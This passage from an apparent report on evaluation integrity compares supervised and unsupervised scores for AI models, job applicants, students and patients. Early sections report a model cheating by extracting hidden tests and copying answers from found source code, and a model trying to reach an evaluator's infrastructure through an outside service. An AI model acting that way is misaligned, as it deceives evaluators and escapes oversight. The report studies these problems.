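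The choice affects some measures far more than others. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person needs to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same type of harness. In some runs the model extracted information about hidden tests, and in one task it found source code that revealed the expected answer.

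| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

All three estimates use the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. A percentage score weights every task equally, whereas a time horizon this long depends mostly on the longest tasks, and there are few of those. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of these long tasks, which is why the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

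METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art. METR also cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might cheat much less often on another harness and have a less ambiguous time horizon.

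The conditions of the evaluation also limited its independence. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

### Help that never enters the log

A transcript contains only what the harness records. If someone works out the answer to a task and puts a hint in the prompt, the hint will appear in the transcript if the harness records the full prompt. If they instead correct the model's answer after the run and before uploading it, the transcript will be accurate but won't show the help. Comparing the uploaded answer with the last one in the transcript would reveal the correction, unless the person also edited the transcript.

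The same applies to a dishonest harness, because the program that supplies the answers usually also writes the log and could leave out the message that contained them. A reader might then notice that the model used a file name or number that appeared nowhere earlier in the log, but the model could also have memorised it in training. Shao and colleagues found three runs in which a model without tools seemed to recall the solution. Their reader flagged none of them, as intended, because nothing in those runs gave the model access to the answer.

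Publishing only selected runs can mislead readers even if every published log is authentic. A submitter can run a benchmark ten times and upload the best result, and that run's transcripts won't show that the other nine exist. Terminal-Bench's requirement covers successful trials, where any false points would be, but a reader who has only those can't check whether the failed trials had different settings. Providers may also withhold part of the record. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating.

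Records kept by a separate system are harder to manipulate. During one AISI test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and AISI's security systems raised an alert. A network log kept separately can show whether a supposedly offline agent contacted the outside world, whatever its transcript contains. Cryptographic signatures can reveal later changes to a log. Neither method would detect a person reading the questions on one screen and typing hints on another.

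## Supervised and unsupervised tests in education and job selection

Schools and employers also have trouble checking scores from unsupervised tests. Someone who takes a test at home can search for the answers or ask a friend, and the finished test looks the same as an honest one. Psychologists have studied this by comparing scores from supervised (proctored) and unsupervised tests, and they have far more of these comparisons than AI evaluators do.

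### The average advantage of unsupervised tests

*A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) combined 109 comparisons from 49 studies with 100,434 participants. Scores were on average 0.20 standard deviations higher in unsupervised tests than in supervised ones, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.31.

If scores follow a normal distribution, an average score on the unsupervised test would put someone at the 58th percentile of the supervised test-takers instead of the 50th. The ends of the interval correspond to the 54th and 62nd percentiles. The difference matters more near a cut-off. If the top 10% of supervised candidates reach a pass mark, about 14% of unsupervised ones would reach it, so an employer who used it would interview 40% more people.

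Different patterns of cheating can produce the same average gain. Everyone might gain 0.20 standard deviations, or one person in ten might gain 2 while the other nine gain nothing. In the second case, a few scores would be badly wrong and the rest would be accurate.

The gap also varied a lot between studies. If all the studies had been estimating the same gap, the interval from 100,000 people would have extended about 0.02 to either side, but it actually extends about 0.10.

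Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs examined whether this variation depended on the stakes of the test, measures against cheating, the use of paper or computers, or how easily people could find the answers online. Only the last made a significant difference, with smaller gaps on tasks that were hard to search for. Stakes may still matter, but the lack of a significant effect suggests that a low-stakes test isn't automatically safe.

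They attribute the gap to cheating, but people may also score higher because they feel less anxious when nobody is watching. The searchability result favours the cheating explanation, because there is no obvious reason why anxiety would lower scores mainly on questions that people could look up.

### Which tasks outside help improves

An experiment described in a review by Scherrer and colleagues gives more direct evidence on the effect of searchable answers. Researchers randomly assigned 295 American adults to take tests with or without video recording. The unsupervised group did better on questions whose answers could be looked up, but not on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern.

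The rest of the review is consistent with this. Most of the recent studies of university exams found higher scores without supervision. Of nine studies that used intelligence tests, mainly reasoning puzzles, five found no significant difference, three had mixed results, and one found higher scores *with* supervision.

Searchability doesn't cover every kind of help, though. A person can cheat on a memory test by writing the items down. On a processing-speed test, which consists of simple tasks done against the clock, any attempt to cheat wastes time. Scherrer and colleagues therefore prefer to classify tasks by "cheatability", or how much a person could gain from any kind of forbidden help.

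In one study, 226 people in Germany took an intelligence test at home for a fixed payment. The test took about two and a half hours. Of the 149 people who agreed to be filmed by webcam, 74 were randomly assigned to be filmed and 75 to take the test unfilmed. The other 77 had refused.

Supervision had no significant overall effect, but its effect differed significantly between abilities. The filmed group scored slightly lower than the others on short-term memory and slightly higher on reasoning and processing speed, though none of these differences was significant on its own.

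The researchers think their findings conflict with the meta-analysis and suggest that its result may not apply to intelligence tests. Their experiment is too small to support this suggestion on its own, because with about 75 people in each group, it had at most a one-in-four chance of detecting a gap of 0.20 standard deviations on any single ability.

Measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same ability in the same way under each condition, held for reasoning, processing speed and divergent thinking (producing many different ideas). It did not hold for memory, where four of the nine tasks differed in relative difficulty between the groups. If unfilmed people had been taking notes, those four tasks should have been easier for them. Two were, but a third was easier for the filmed group, and the fourth was easier only for the people who had refused the camera. Scherrer and colleagues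 recommend supervising memory tests, which is sensible because notes would obviously help, but the results give only mixed support for it.

The recordings showed three of the 74 filmed people (4%) cheating, for example by photographing the screen or writing notes. That is probably an underestimate even for this group. The reviewers watched most of the video at eight times normal speed without sound and had no recording of the screen, so they could have missed someone searching in another window. The participants also knew they were on camera, so the figure doesn't measure how many people cheat when nobody is watching.

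### People who refuse supervision

Many studies compare people who accepted supervision with people who didn't, and these groups may also differ in other ways. The German experiment can separate the effect of supervision from these other differences because it had a third group, who agreed to be filmed but weren't. Comparing them with the filmed group shows the effect of the camera, and comparing them with the group who refused shows how people who accept a camera differ from those who don't.

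Comparing test-takers who agree to be filmed with those who refuse can misstate the effect of supervision, because the two groups might score differently even without a camera. Suppose the willing group would average 104 points unfilmed, the refusers would average 100, and filming lowers scores by 2 points. The willing group then averages 102 when filmed, and a researcher who compares it with the refusers will conclude that supervision raises scores by 2 points, when it actually lowers them by 2.

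Something like this may have happened with divergent thinking. The filmed group scored significantly higher than the refusers, but the people who agreed to filming and weren't filmed did not score as low as the refusers. A study without this third group could easily have attributed the difference to filming. However, the result was only just significant ($p = 0.046$) and was one of a dozen comparisons, so it could also be due to chance.

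People who refused the camera had no general advantage over the other groups, so refusal was not a sign of an inflated score. People can refuse for other reasons, such as privacy. Refusal might mean something different when a job depends on the test.

### Larger comparisons with no supervision

In *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection*, Norrøne and Nordmo (2025) analysed 537 Norwegian Armed Forces candidates who took an unsupervised test at home and two sets of supervised tests. The second supervised set provides a baseline for how much scores ordinarily vary.

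The home scores agreed with the supervised scores about as well as the two supervised sets agreed with each other, and showed no sign of inflation. Fewer than 1% of candidates had suspiciously high scores at home, and similarly large differences occurred between the two supervised sets. However, 5% of candidates reported technical problems or interruptions during the home test, which can lower a score.

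These results are reassuring about tests of this kind, which mostly measured reasoning, but they may not apply to tests of knowledge. If the candidates knew that supervised tests would follow, they also had less reason to cheat at home.

Answers to university exam questions are easier to look up. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, compared exam scores from before and after an American university suddenly closed in spring 2020. In 18 courses, nearly 2,000 students took supervised exams in person during the first half of the semester and unsupervised online exams during the second. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.59, compared with 0.74 between the two halves of ordinary semesters, when all exams were in person.

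The online exams ranked students much as the earlier exams did, though probably less accurately. When the comparison included only courses with data from both kinds of semester, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.74, and the difference was no longer significant. Chan and Ahn argue that ranking is what matters, because a teacher can correct for generally higher scores by moving the grade boundaries. That works when the whole class takes the same exams, but not when one student's unsupervised score is compared with another's supervised score.

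They also looked for signs that weaker students had cheated more. If so, those students' online scores should have been higher than their earlier results predicted, but there was no such pattern. Cheating may have been rare, or it may not have helped much, since a student who hasn't learned the material may not know what to look up. All students could also have gained by a similar amount.

Newton (2023) replied in *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating* that such exams are inherently insecure and so can't be meaningful. This seems too strong for spring 2020, when the scores clearly carried some information. It is more convincing as a warning about later semesters, because nothing about the exams prevented cheating from becoming more common or more effective. Chan and Ahn acknowledge this risk, and their data predate ChatGPT.

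### A supervisor in the room or on a screen

Some studies that seem reassuring about remote testing don't include an unsupervised condition. *Effect of Remote Proctoring of the Orthopaedic In-training Examination on Scores* (Wongworawat, Incrocci and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,834 trainee surgeons supervised in person with 2,571 who took the exam remotely under online supervision. On average, the remote group got 0.75 fewer of the 267 questions right, with a 95% interval from 2.04 fewer to 0.53 more.

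This is strong evidence that the average scores were close. An advantage of 0.20 standard deviations would have been about four questions, far outside the interval. But both groups were supervised, so the result can't show what would happen if nobody watched. The training programmes also chose which form of supervision to use, so the two groups may have differed in ability. Nobody checked whether supervision in the room was equally strict everywhere.

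Gnambs and Lenhard (2024), in *Remote Testing of Reading Comprehension in 8-Year-Old Children*, also compared two supervised settings. In their study, 1,590 children took a reading test either at school (on paper or a computer) or at home with a professional test administrator (on a tablet or a laptop). Some questions worked differently depending on the setting or device, but this barely affected total scores. Testing at home had a small effect only on children with below-average reading skills. Using several devices in each setting helped separate the effect of the device from that of the location, much as an AI tester might separate the effect of a harness from that of supervision.

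### Unsupervised scores since ChatGPT

Almost all the evidence in the meta-analysis and the 2020 university study comes from a time when cheating meant searching, using notes or asking another person. Since November 2022, a student has been able to paste a question into a chatbot and get a worked answer.

*Unmonitored Online Exams* (Lannin, Flinn and colleagues, 2025) compared two classes on the same psychology course. Both took identical in-person exams during the semester, but the 2022 class took its final exam in person and the 2023 class took it online without supervision. The online scores were significantly higher. Earlier exam scores strongly predicted final exam scores in the 2022 class but only weakly in the 2023 class. Whether students took the final in person or online predicted their scores better than their past performance did.

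This is a worse result for unsupervised exams than the 2020 result, because both the level and the ranking changed. The timing suggests that chatbots contributed. However, the study compares only two classes from different years, and students could also have used textbooks or helped each other.

The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* reports a more extreme case from an economics course at Brown University. The class averaged 96% on a take-home exam where the average is normally between 65% and 80%, and many answers used the same convoluted proof as ChatGPT. The professor then held the final exam in person, and the average was 48.6%.

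The 47-point drop overstates how much chatbots inflated the take-home scores. The two exams had different questions, and of the 86 students, 18 dropped the course and nine missed the final. Students who had relied on a chatbot may also have learned less, which would lower the supervised score. If the class was as able as earlier ones, comparing its 96% on the take-home exam with the usual averages suggests that chatbots inflated the score by 16 to 31 points.

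The Decoder also reports a study of more than 26,000 Chinese school pupils. Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their exam scores had fallen by 20%. In such cases, the gap between unsupervised and supervised scores widens partly because supervised scores fall, so inflated unsupervised scores explain only part of it.

By contrast, *Testing After ChatGPT* (Dabdoub and Pool, 2026) found that job applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test changed by close to zero, and in no consistent direction, after ChatGPT's release. Deeper Signals, an assessment company, says in its summary that the study covered over a million applicants and the 27 months on either side of the release. It adds that the cognitive test was timed and the personality questions appeared one at a time, which made it harder to copy questions into a chatbot.

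The test format is therefore a plausible reason these applicants differed from the students at Brown, who could work on their exam at home. The data also end in early 2025, and newer tools may be easier to use during a test.

An unchanged average could also hide some successful cheating. Podium's *Many cheat few succeed* reports that about 1 in 5 unsupervised candidates show signs of attempted cheating and about 1 in 20 gain a meaningful advantage. If those 1 in 20 each gained half a standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations, which is close enough to zero to fit Dabdoub and Pool's result. CodeSignal reports that scores rose more than four times as much on unsupervised tests as on supervised ones, but that ratio is hard to interpret without the size of the increases. Podium sells assessments and CodeSignal sells programming tests, so both have a commercial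 interest in the subject.

A chatbot doesn't help everyone equally. *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* describes an experiment with two groups of graduate students, each allowed to use AI tools in one of two exams. Students with access scored higher only when they were adequately prepared. On such a test, AI help would raise the average score and widen the differences between students.

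### What carries over to AI systems

Sorting tasks by how much outside help could raise scores should work for AI models too. Before comparing supervised and unsupervised scores, a tester can separate the benchmark tasks whose answers are available online from the rest. If the gap between the scores appears mainly in tasks with answers online, that suggests the model found answers during the run.

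However, a task that is hard for people to cheat on may be easy for a model, and the reverse:

| Kind of task | Person at home | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Question with a published answer | Easy to look up, if there is time | Easy to look up, if the agent has internet access |
| Remembering a list | Notes are a large and forbidden help | Notes are often a permitted part of the harness |
| Timed reasoning puzzle | Copying it into another tool uses up time | A search or a call to another program may take seconds |
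| Research problem | Finding and understanding the right paper is hard | The agent may find the paper and copy the solution |

The Frontier Science audit found copied solutions even to research problems, which few people would call easy to look up. Time limits seem to protect tests for job applicants, but they probably protect AI tests much less.

Question-level checks also apply to AI models, with the same caution about causes. Some questions in the children's reading test worked differently at home even though an administrator was present, so a question that works differently between conditions is a reason to read the transcripts, not proof that the model had help. Scherrer and colleagues note that comparing groups may miss cheating by a few individuals, but a tester can check a single model by having it repeat each question under both conditions.

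The evidence on people also supports relying on records of behaviour instead of asking the test-taker. Steger, Schroeders and Wilhelm had 315 people take a knowledge test first without supervision and then in a laboratory. People's answers and records of how they behaved during the test were the best predictors of cheating, while self-reports didn't predict it. The UK's AI Security Institute also found models' own accounts unreliable.

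Self-selection affects AI evaluation differently because the developer, not the model, decides whether to accept supervision. An outsider can usually test a publicly available model without the developer's permission, as Epoch AI did, so those comparisons largely avoid self-selection. Observing a developer's own test runs, or testing a model before release, requires consent. Developers who agree may be more careful than those who refuse, in which case good agreement between their reported and controlled scores would be weak evidence about the others. A refusal isn't evidence of inflated scores, since a developer may want to protect trade secrets or avoid the cost.

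To deal with this, an outside body could draw on the design of the German experiment and choose at random which test runs to observe among developers who agree to observation. The difference in scores between observed and unobserved runs would estimate the effect of supervision for those developers. The body would separately report results from developers who refused, without assuming that the estimate applied to them.

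The average gap between groups of people cannot be used to correct a model's score. A standard deviation depends on how much a particular group's scores vary, so a gap of 0.20 standard deviations would be 2 points on a leaderboard where models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 5 points where it is 25. Subtracting either figure from every score would also penalise models that had no help and correct too little for any that had a lot. The gap can also change quickly, as it seems to have done for university exams once students had chatbots.

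Testers can reset a model between runs, which avoids the practice effects that distort studies that test the same person twice. *Setting Doesn't Matter Much*, a meta-analysis comparing tests taken alone with tests taken in a group, found a gap of 0.19 standard deviations in studies that used different people in each setting. Across all studies, the gap was 0.09 standard deviations and not significant, probably because practice effects obscured it in studies that tested the same people twice.

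Nervousness in front of a supervisor and loss of concentration when nobody is watching are common explanations for differences between people's supervised and unsupervised scores, but neither has been shown to affect models. A model might still react to signs that it is taking a test, but if the prompt, tools and budget stay the same, it has no way to notice that someone is observing the run. A gap that remains after matching those conditions therefore has fewer innocent explanations than it would for a person.

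Students can practise for an exam, but a developer can tune a model to a benchmark over hundreds of runs, and supervision doesn't remove that advantage. An exam room was enough to remove the help students had at Brown, but testing a tuned model also requires questions that differ from those in the benchmark.

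## Remote and in-person testing in clinics

Clinicians who test a patient remotely need to know whether that patient would have got the same result in the clinic. Clinical studies usually test the same people in both settings and compare each person's two results, because an average difference near zero can hide differences for individual patients.

### Memory and language tests by video

Neuropsychological tests measure abilities such as memory, attention and language, and can help diagnose dementia. In remote testing, a psychologist gives the instructions and watches the patient over a video link. Most studies comparing this with in-person testing use a counterbalanced crossover, in which every patient is tested both ways, some starting by video and others in person. This lets researchers separate the effect of the setting from gains due to practice.

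*Neuropsychological Test Administration by Videoconference* (Brearly, Shura and colleagues, 2017) combined 12 crossover studies. *A Teleneuropsychology Protocol for the Cognitive Assessment of Older Adults During COVID-19* gives their total number of participants as 497. The results varied too much for a meaningful overall average, but they showed patterns by type of test. Video made no difference to scores for repeating digits, learning word lists or listing words from a category. On the Boston Naming Test, in which patients name pictures, video scores were a tenth of a standard deviation lower, equivalent to 1.5 points on an IQ scale. Tests that involve movement gave results too mixed to interpret. Scores also varied more in studies with slower connections or older participants.

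A newer meta-analysis, *Are tele-neuropsychology and in-person assessment scores meaningfully different?*, covers 24 studies, 1,197 participants and 46 tests. In-person scores were 0.01 standard deviations higher on average (95% interval −0.01 to 0.04). The prediction interval, which estimates where the true difference in a new study would fall, runs from −0.04 to 0.07. This is strong evidence that average scores hardly differ between remote and in-person testing, although the researchers found signs that studies showing no difference were more likely to be published.

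The 0.01 gives no idea of how far individual patients' scores move. It is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the patients' differences, so it would be the same if everyone's scores moved ten times as far. *Validating virtual administration of neuropsychological testing in Parkinson disease* reports on individuals. Up to 35 patients took each test both ways, and the averages were mostly close. The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

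$$ICC = \frac{V_{\text{people}}}{V_{\text{people}} + V_{\text{setting}} + V_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $V_{\text{people}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between people, $V_{\text{setting}}$ comes from any overall shift between settings, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is everything else. Only 3 of the 14 scores had good reliability. For drawing a clock, the averages were 5.2 in person and 5.5 by video, but the ICC was 0.15.

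A low ICC can have causes other than video. People's scores also change between two visits to the same clinic, and the ICC falls when everyone in the sample has a similar ability. A second in-person test would provide the missing baseline.

Some video tests also rely on a person at the patient's end. Clark (2025), in *Teleneuropsychology in Clinical Practice*, describes a service in which a neuropsychologist at a hospital in Madison, Wisconsin, tests patients at rural clinics. A nurse or other trained staff member is with the patient, along with the test materials, and a document camera can show the psychologist what is happening on the table. *How, when, and for whom* describes similar arrangements in earlier research, in which the local staff weren't specialists.

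Results from such a service may not apply to a patient who takes the test alone at home. The newer meta-analysis found that studies adapted the tests in very different ways and reported the changes inconsistently, so its average can't be taken as the result for any one testing arrangement. In this report, having a helper lay out the booklets counts as a test condition, but a helper's hint at an answer counts as assistance.

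### Cognitive tests with nobody watching

A psychologist on a video call can notice that a patient has misunderstood the task or is writing down the words to remember. When nobody is watching, these problems can go unnoticed, so evidence that video testing works doesn't support unsupervised testing. The location of a test doesn't show whether it was supervised. In *A Computerized Cognitive Assessment Battery Optimized for At‐Home Testing*, for example, Hall, Baldo and colleagues (2025) used a proctored test both at home and in the laboratory.

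In *Comparing Web-Based and Lab-Based Cognitive Assessment* (2020), Backx, Skirrow and colleagues gave 51 healthy adults seven computerised tests at home without supervision and in a laboratory, about a week apart. Some of the researchers worked for Cambridge Cognition, which makes the tests.

None of the nine accuracy scores differed significantly between settings. Their ICCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.67, and only three reached the 0.60 that the researchers required. The low ICCs are less concerning because correlations between the settings were similar to those in earlier studies that simply repeated the tests.

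The evidence that accuracy was the same is weaker. For each of the nine scores, the 95% interval includes a difference, in one direction, of half the standard deviation of people's differences between settings. The check on agreement also required at least 95% of people to fall within the limits of agreement. This was too easy, because those limits come from the same data and will contain about 95% of people however wide they are. It was also too arbitrary, because with 51 people, a score passed this part of the check with 49 inside the limits and failed with 48.

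Reaction times clearly differed between settings. On a test of recognising emotions in faces, the average was 1,174 milliseconds in the laboratory and 1,471 at home. This measure nevertheless had the highest correlation between settings, 0.73. Its ICC was lower, at 0.61, because the overall slowdown at home reduces the ICC but not the correlation.

Backx and colleagues think differences in computer hardware were the likely cause. But everyone used a touch-screen tablet in the laboratory and a mouse or trackpad at home, so their study can't separate the effect of the device from the effect of being unsupervised. *Development and Validation of the IC3*, a 2025 study of an online test for people who have had a stroke, could separate the two. Supervised and unsupervised results differed on only two tasks, both involving movement, and the difference disappeared after the researchers allowed for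 the device.

In Backx and colleagues' study, 49 of the 51 people had complete data from their home sessions. For the other two (4%), one test ended early because they had made too many errors. But about a third of participants reported being distracted or switched to another browser window during each home test. The researchers also excluded five extreme values, all from home sessions. The exclusions may have been right, but they make home testing look more dependable than it would be for a clinician who has only one result and cannot tell whether it is an outlier.

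Other comparisons are also reassuring but limited. *Web-Based Cognitive Testing of Older Adults in Person Versus at Home* found no significant differences between the two settings in healthy older adults, though the result for one memory score was uncertain. *Thirty-Five Years of Computerized Cognitive Assessment of Aging* describes two comparisons that also found no significant differences, one with 19 healthy young adults and one with 27 people with Parkinson's disease. Studies this small could easily miss a modest effect. Research volunteers also have little reason to cheat, unlike someone whose driving licence depends on the result.

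### Two settings for blood pressure

Clinicians use blood pressure readings from both the doctor's office and the home, and accept that the two settings differ. Office readings are often higher, partly because some people become anxious around medical staff (the white-coat effect). The upper number in a reading, systolic pressure, is the pressure when the heart beats, and the lower number, diastolic pressure, is the pressure between beats. AHA (2025), the American Heart Association's guideline on high blood pressure, gives these corresponding values in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

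| Office | Home |
|---|---|
| 120/80 | 120/80 |
| 130/80 | 130/80 |
| 140/90 | 135/85 |
| 160/100 | 145/90 |

Doctors who applied the office threshold of 140/90 to home readings would miss a patient at 137/87, which is above the corresponding home threshold of 135/85. The gap between office and home systolic values widens as pressure rises, from zero at an office reading of 130 to 5 mmHg at 140 and 15 mmHg at 160. The American guideline now defines high blood pressure from 130/80, where the home and office values are the same, so separate thresholds matter mainly at higher levels. It also recommends caution in using the corresponding values, because they come mostly from observational studies in Europe, Australia and Asia.

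Home and office readings are both useful. Home readings are more numerous, and the evidence suggests that they predict heart disease and strokes better, but trials showing that drugs prevent these illnesses used office readings to adjust the dose. Disagreement between the two can also be informative, because high pressure only in the office carries less risk than high pressure in both places, and high pressure only at home (masked hypertension) would go unnoticed without home readings. The guideline recommends measurements outside the office to confirm a diagnosis.

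In *Comparison of unattended, attended and routine clinic systolic blood pressure measurements*, an automatic device measured the blood pressure of 85 patients with and without a member of staff present. Systolic pressure was 4.1 mmHg lower without one. The difference was 6.3 mmHg in patients who had the attended reading first and 1.9 mmHg in those who had it second. If pressure also falls as a patient settles down, the effect of having staff present is the average of these two differences, about 4.1 mmHg, and the effect of settling is half the gap between them, about 2.2 mmHg. If every patient had had the attended reading first, the effect of settling would have been wrongly included in the estimate of the effect of staff.

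### A small average difference and a single patient

*Remote multimodality monitoring of maternal physiology* compared home and clinic readings taken within 48 hours of each other during and after pregnancy. Home systolic pressure was 0.8 mmHg higher on average, but the limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of individual differences, were −15.6 and 17.3 mmHg. A woman with a clinic reading of 128 could therefore expect a home reading between about 112 and 145. That range includes every systolic home value in the guideline's table. The small average difference is useful for studying a population, but it doesn't let a doctor substitute a patient's home reading for her clinic reading, or the reverse.

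Averaging many readings helps but doesn't remove the problem. *Concordance between awake blood pressure on home and ambulatory blood pressure monitoring* (Ghazi, Levitan and colleagues, 2026) compared up to a week of home readings with a day of readings from a device that patients wore. The 510 patients were at least 65 and taking blood pressure drugs. The average systolic difference was again 0.8 mmHg, with limits of −20.7 and 22.3. The two methods put 123 patients, almost a quarter, in different categories, even though they classified similar numbers as having uncontrolled blood pressure (330 from home readings and 325 from the worn device). Similarly, the number of AI models above a threshold on a leaderboard could be the same with and without supervised, standardised testing, even if different models were above it.

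The average gap between office and home blood pressure readings also varies between groups. *Home versus Clinic Blood Pressure Monitoring* reports a gap of 20.5 mmHg in its own patients, but cites a meta-analysis in which clinic readings were only 3.8 mmHg higher overall, 6.5 in Europe and 2.7 in Asia. In *Prevalence and factors affecting home blood pressure documentation in routine clinical care*, office readings were 9.6 mmHg higher on average, yet home readings were lower on only 60% of the days when both were taken. Among Ghazi and colleagues' patients, home readings were about 4 mmHg higher than carefully taken office readings.

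### Routine readings and careful ones

Home monitoring is unsupervised, but it can be well standardised. Ghazi and colleagues trained their patients, checked their technique and gave them all the same tested device, which took two readings each time. Many AI scores are obtained without supervision or standardisation, so they are more like the readings busy clinics take in whatever way is convenient.

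*Routine versus standardized blood pressure measurements* (Gästgivars, Ögren and colleagues, 2026) compared routine blood pressure readings with ones that trained nurses took under a fixed protocol. In 9,567 Swedish patients, the routine systolic readings were 4.0 mmHg higher on average, with limits of agreement from −26.8 to 34.8 mmHg. Those limits include real changes in the patients' blood pressure, since the two readings were typically 84 days apart. Of the patients who had high blood pressure by the routine reading, 21% did not have it by the standardised one.

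Routine readings exceeded standardised ones by an average of 6.8 mmHg when a doctor took the routine reading and 1.0 mmHg when someone else did. The doctors' and other staff's routine readings were almost equal on average (135.9 and 134.9), but their patients' standardised readings differed (129.1 and 133.9), so the two groups of patients were not alike. Some of the apparent effect of the doctor may therefore reflect which patients see a doctor and why, which is a reason not to subtract a different amount for each group.

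Gästgivars and colleagues also followed patients for an average of 12.6 years to check which kind of reading was more informative. Compared with normal pressure, a standardised reading of at least 140/90 was associated with 2.11 times the risk of a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, while a routine reading that high was associated with 1.43 times the risk. Routine readings are noisier, and correcting their average cannot restore the information lost to that noise.

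### Whether AI scores could have separate thresholds

Suppose a developer must take extra precautions if its model scores at least 60% on a controlled test of dangerous skills. If unsupervised scores are always 10 points higher, an unsupervised threshold of 70% would identify the same models. The threshold could still be converted if the offset changed with the score, as it does for blood pressure, as long as the same rule applied to all models. But if the offset varies from model to model, a threshold of 70% will include some models that score below 60% on the controlled test and exclude others that score above it.

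To find out, testers would need both scores for perhaps ten or more models from several developers, on the same tasks and with each condition fixed. They would repeat the runs to measure chance variation. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the models' gaps and $SE$ the typical standard error of one gap, the spread that chance doesn't explain is

$$\tau^2 = s_d^2 - SE^2$$

For ten models, a rough 95% prediction interval for the true gap of the next model is

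$$\bar{d} \pm 2.3\sqrt{\tau^2 + s_d^2/10}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average gap. With an average of 10 points, a standard deviation of 5 and a standard error of 3, $\tau$ is 4 and the interval runs from about 0 to 20. A model with an unsupervised score of 70% could then have a controlled score anywhere from 50% to 70%, even before allowing for noise in its own result. If the gaps had a standard deviation of only 3, chance would explain all the spread, and the interval would shrink to about 8 to 12. The rule should then face new models that played no part in fitting it, and another check whenever the harness changes.

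The harness experiments are evidence against applying the same offset to all agents' scores. Changing the harness moved some models' scores much more than others', and its effect on GPT-6 Astra also depended on the reasoning effort. Donahue's paired scores from developers and outsiders imply limits of agreement of roughly −17 to 27 points. Those pairs mix many benchmarks and settings, so the limits could be narrower for a single well-defined comparison.

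Simple question-and-answer tests look more promising, but the gaps in Epoch AI's small comparison on GPQA Diamond were hardly large enough to need a second threshold. Separate thresholds for agent tests would be premature, because so far the offset seems stable mainly where it is too small to matter.

Medical researchers can also set a threshold without converting readings between settings, by studying how readings from each setting predict illness. The equivalent for AI would be to check how well each kind of score predicts actual misuse or success at real work. That would take much longer than comparing two scores, and models might be obsolete before the results arrived.

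### Recording what happened during the test

Clinical studies can explain some disagreements because they record the circumstances of each test. The same details have close counterparts in AI evaluation.

| Clinical record | What it can explain | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Device and input method | Slower reactions on a home computer | Harness, provider, hardware and model version |
| Interruptions | A slow or incomplete test | Timeouts, failed requests, truncated answers and restarts |
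| Helper present, and what they did | Help with materials, or with answers | Any person or program that stepped in, with the time and content |
| Sessions stopped or excluded | An average based only on good sessions | Every run started, including those left out of the score |

The brand of a device can matter as much as its type. *How Accurate Are Home Blood Pressure Devices in Use?* compared patients' own monitors with a mercury gauge and found systolic limits of agreement from −13 to 11 mmHg. Among the inaccurate monitors, one brand tended to read too high and another too low. Averaging across brands would hide both errors, just as averaging AI scores across providers can hide a faulty provider.

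A record of an interruption is more useful if it includes the kind of interruption. Backx and colleagues' database grouped people who said they had been distracted with people who had opened another browser window. The second group might have been looking something up, but nobody could check afterwards. Logs of AI runs should likewise record dropped connections separately from unexpected visits to outside websites.

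Helpers can also make the controlled result better than the unsupervised one. In Backx and colleagues' laboratory sessions, the supervisor stepped in four times, three times to adjust the volume and once to explain a task again. People tested at home had no such help. Similarly, an engineer might restart a crashed container during a controlled AI run. If nobody does this for the unsupervised run, its score may be lower for a reason unrelated to the model's ability.

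Even with complete records, testers can't separate the effects of two conditions that always change together. If all the unsupervised runs of a model use one harness and all the controlled runs use another, testers would need to run at least one of the harnesses under both conditions to learn which change affected the score.

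## Repeating part of an unsupervised result under control

Rerunning a whole benchmark under control can cost as much as the original test. Employers who test job applicants online use a cheaper method. Every applicant takes a long test at home, and those who pass take a shorter, supervised verification test. The employer then checks whether a single level of ability could plausibly explain both results. If it could, the employer keeps the home score, because the longer test is more precise. The International Test Commission, which publishes guidelines for psychological testing, has recommended this kind of confirmation since 2006 for unsupervised tests with serious consequences, such as hiring tests.

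Nye, Do and colleagues (2008) compared unsupervised and supervised results for 856 job applicants from nine European countries. They found no evidence of cheating and some evidence that supervised scores were higher. The test measured perceptual speed, on which cheating tends to waste time. The applicants had also already taken a similar test, so practice may have raised their supervised scores, which can hide inflation in the unsupervised scores.

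### Whether two results fit one ability

In 2010, Guo and Drasgow proposed two statistics for comparing the results. The simpler one is a Z-test:

$$Z = \frac{\hat\theta_u - \hat\theta_v}{\sqrt{SE_u^2 + SE_v^2}}$$

Here $\hat\theta_u$ and $\hat\theta_v$ are the abilities estimated from the unsupervised test and the verification test, and each $SE$ is the standard error of an estimate. Suppose an applicant's estimated ability is 1.2 at home and 0.4 under supervision, on a scale where ability has a standard deviation of about 1. If the standard errors are 0.30 and 0.45, $Z$ is $0.8/0.54$, or 1.48. An employer who accepts a 1% risk of accusing an honest applicant rejects the home score only if $Z$ is above 2.33, so this applicant passes. With these standard errors, the home estimate would have to be more than 1.26 above the supervised one to be rejected.

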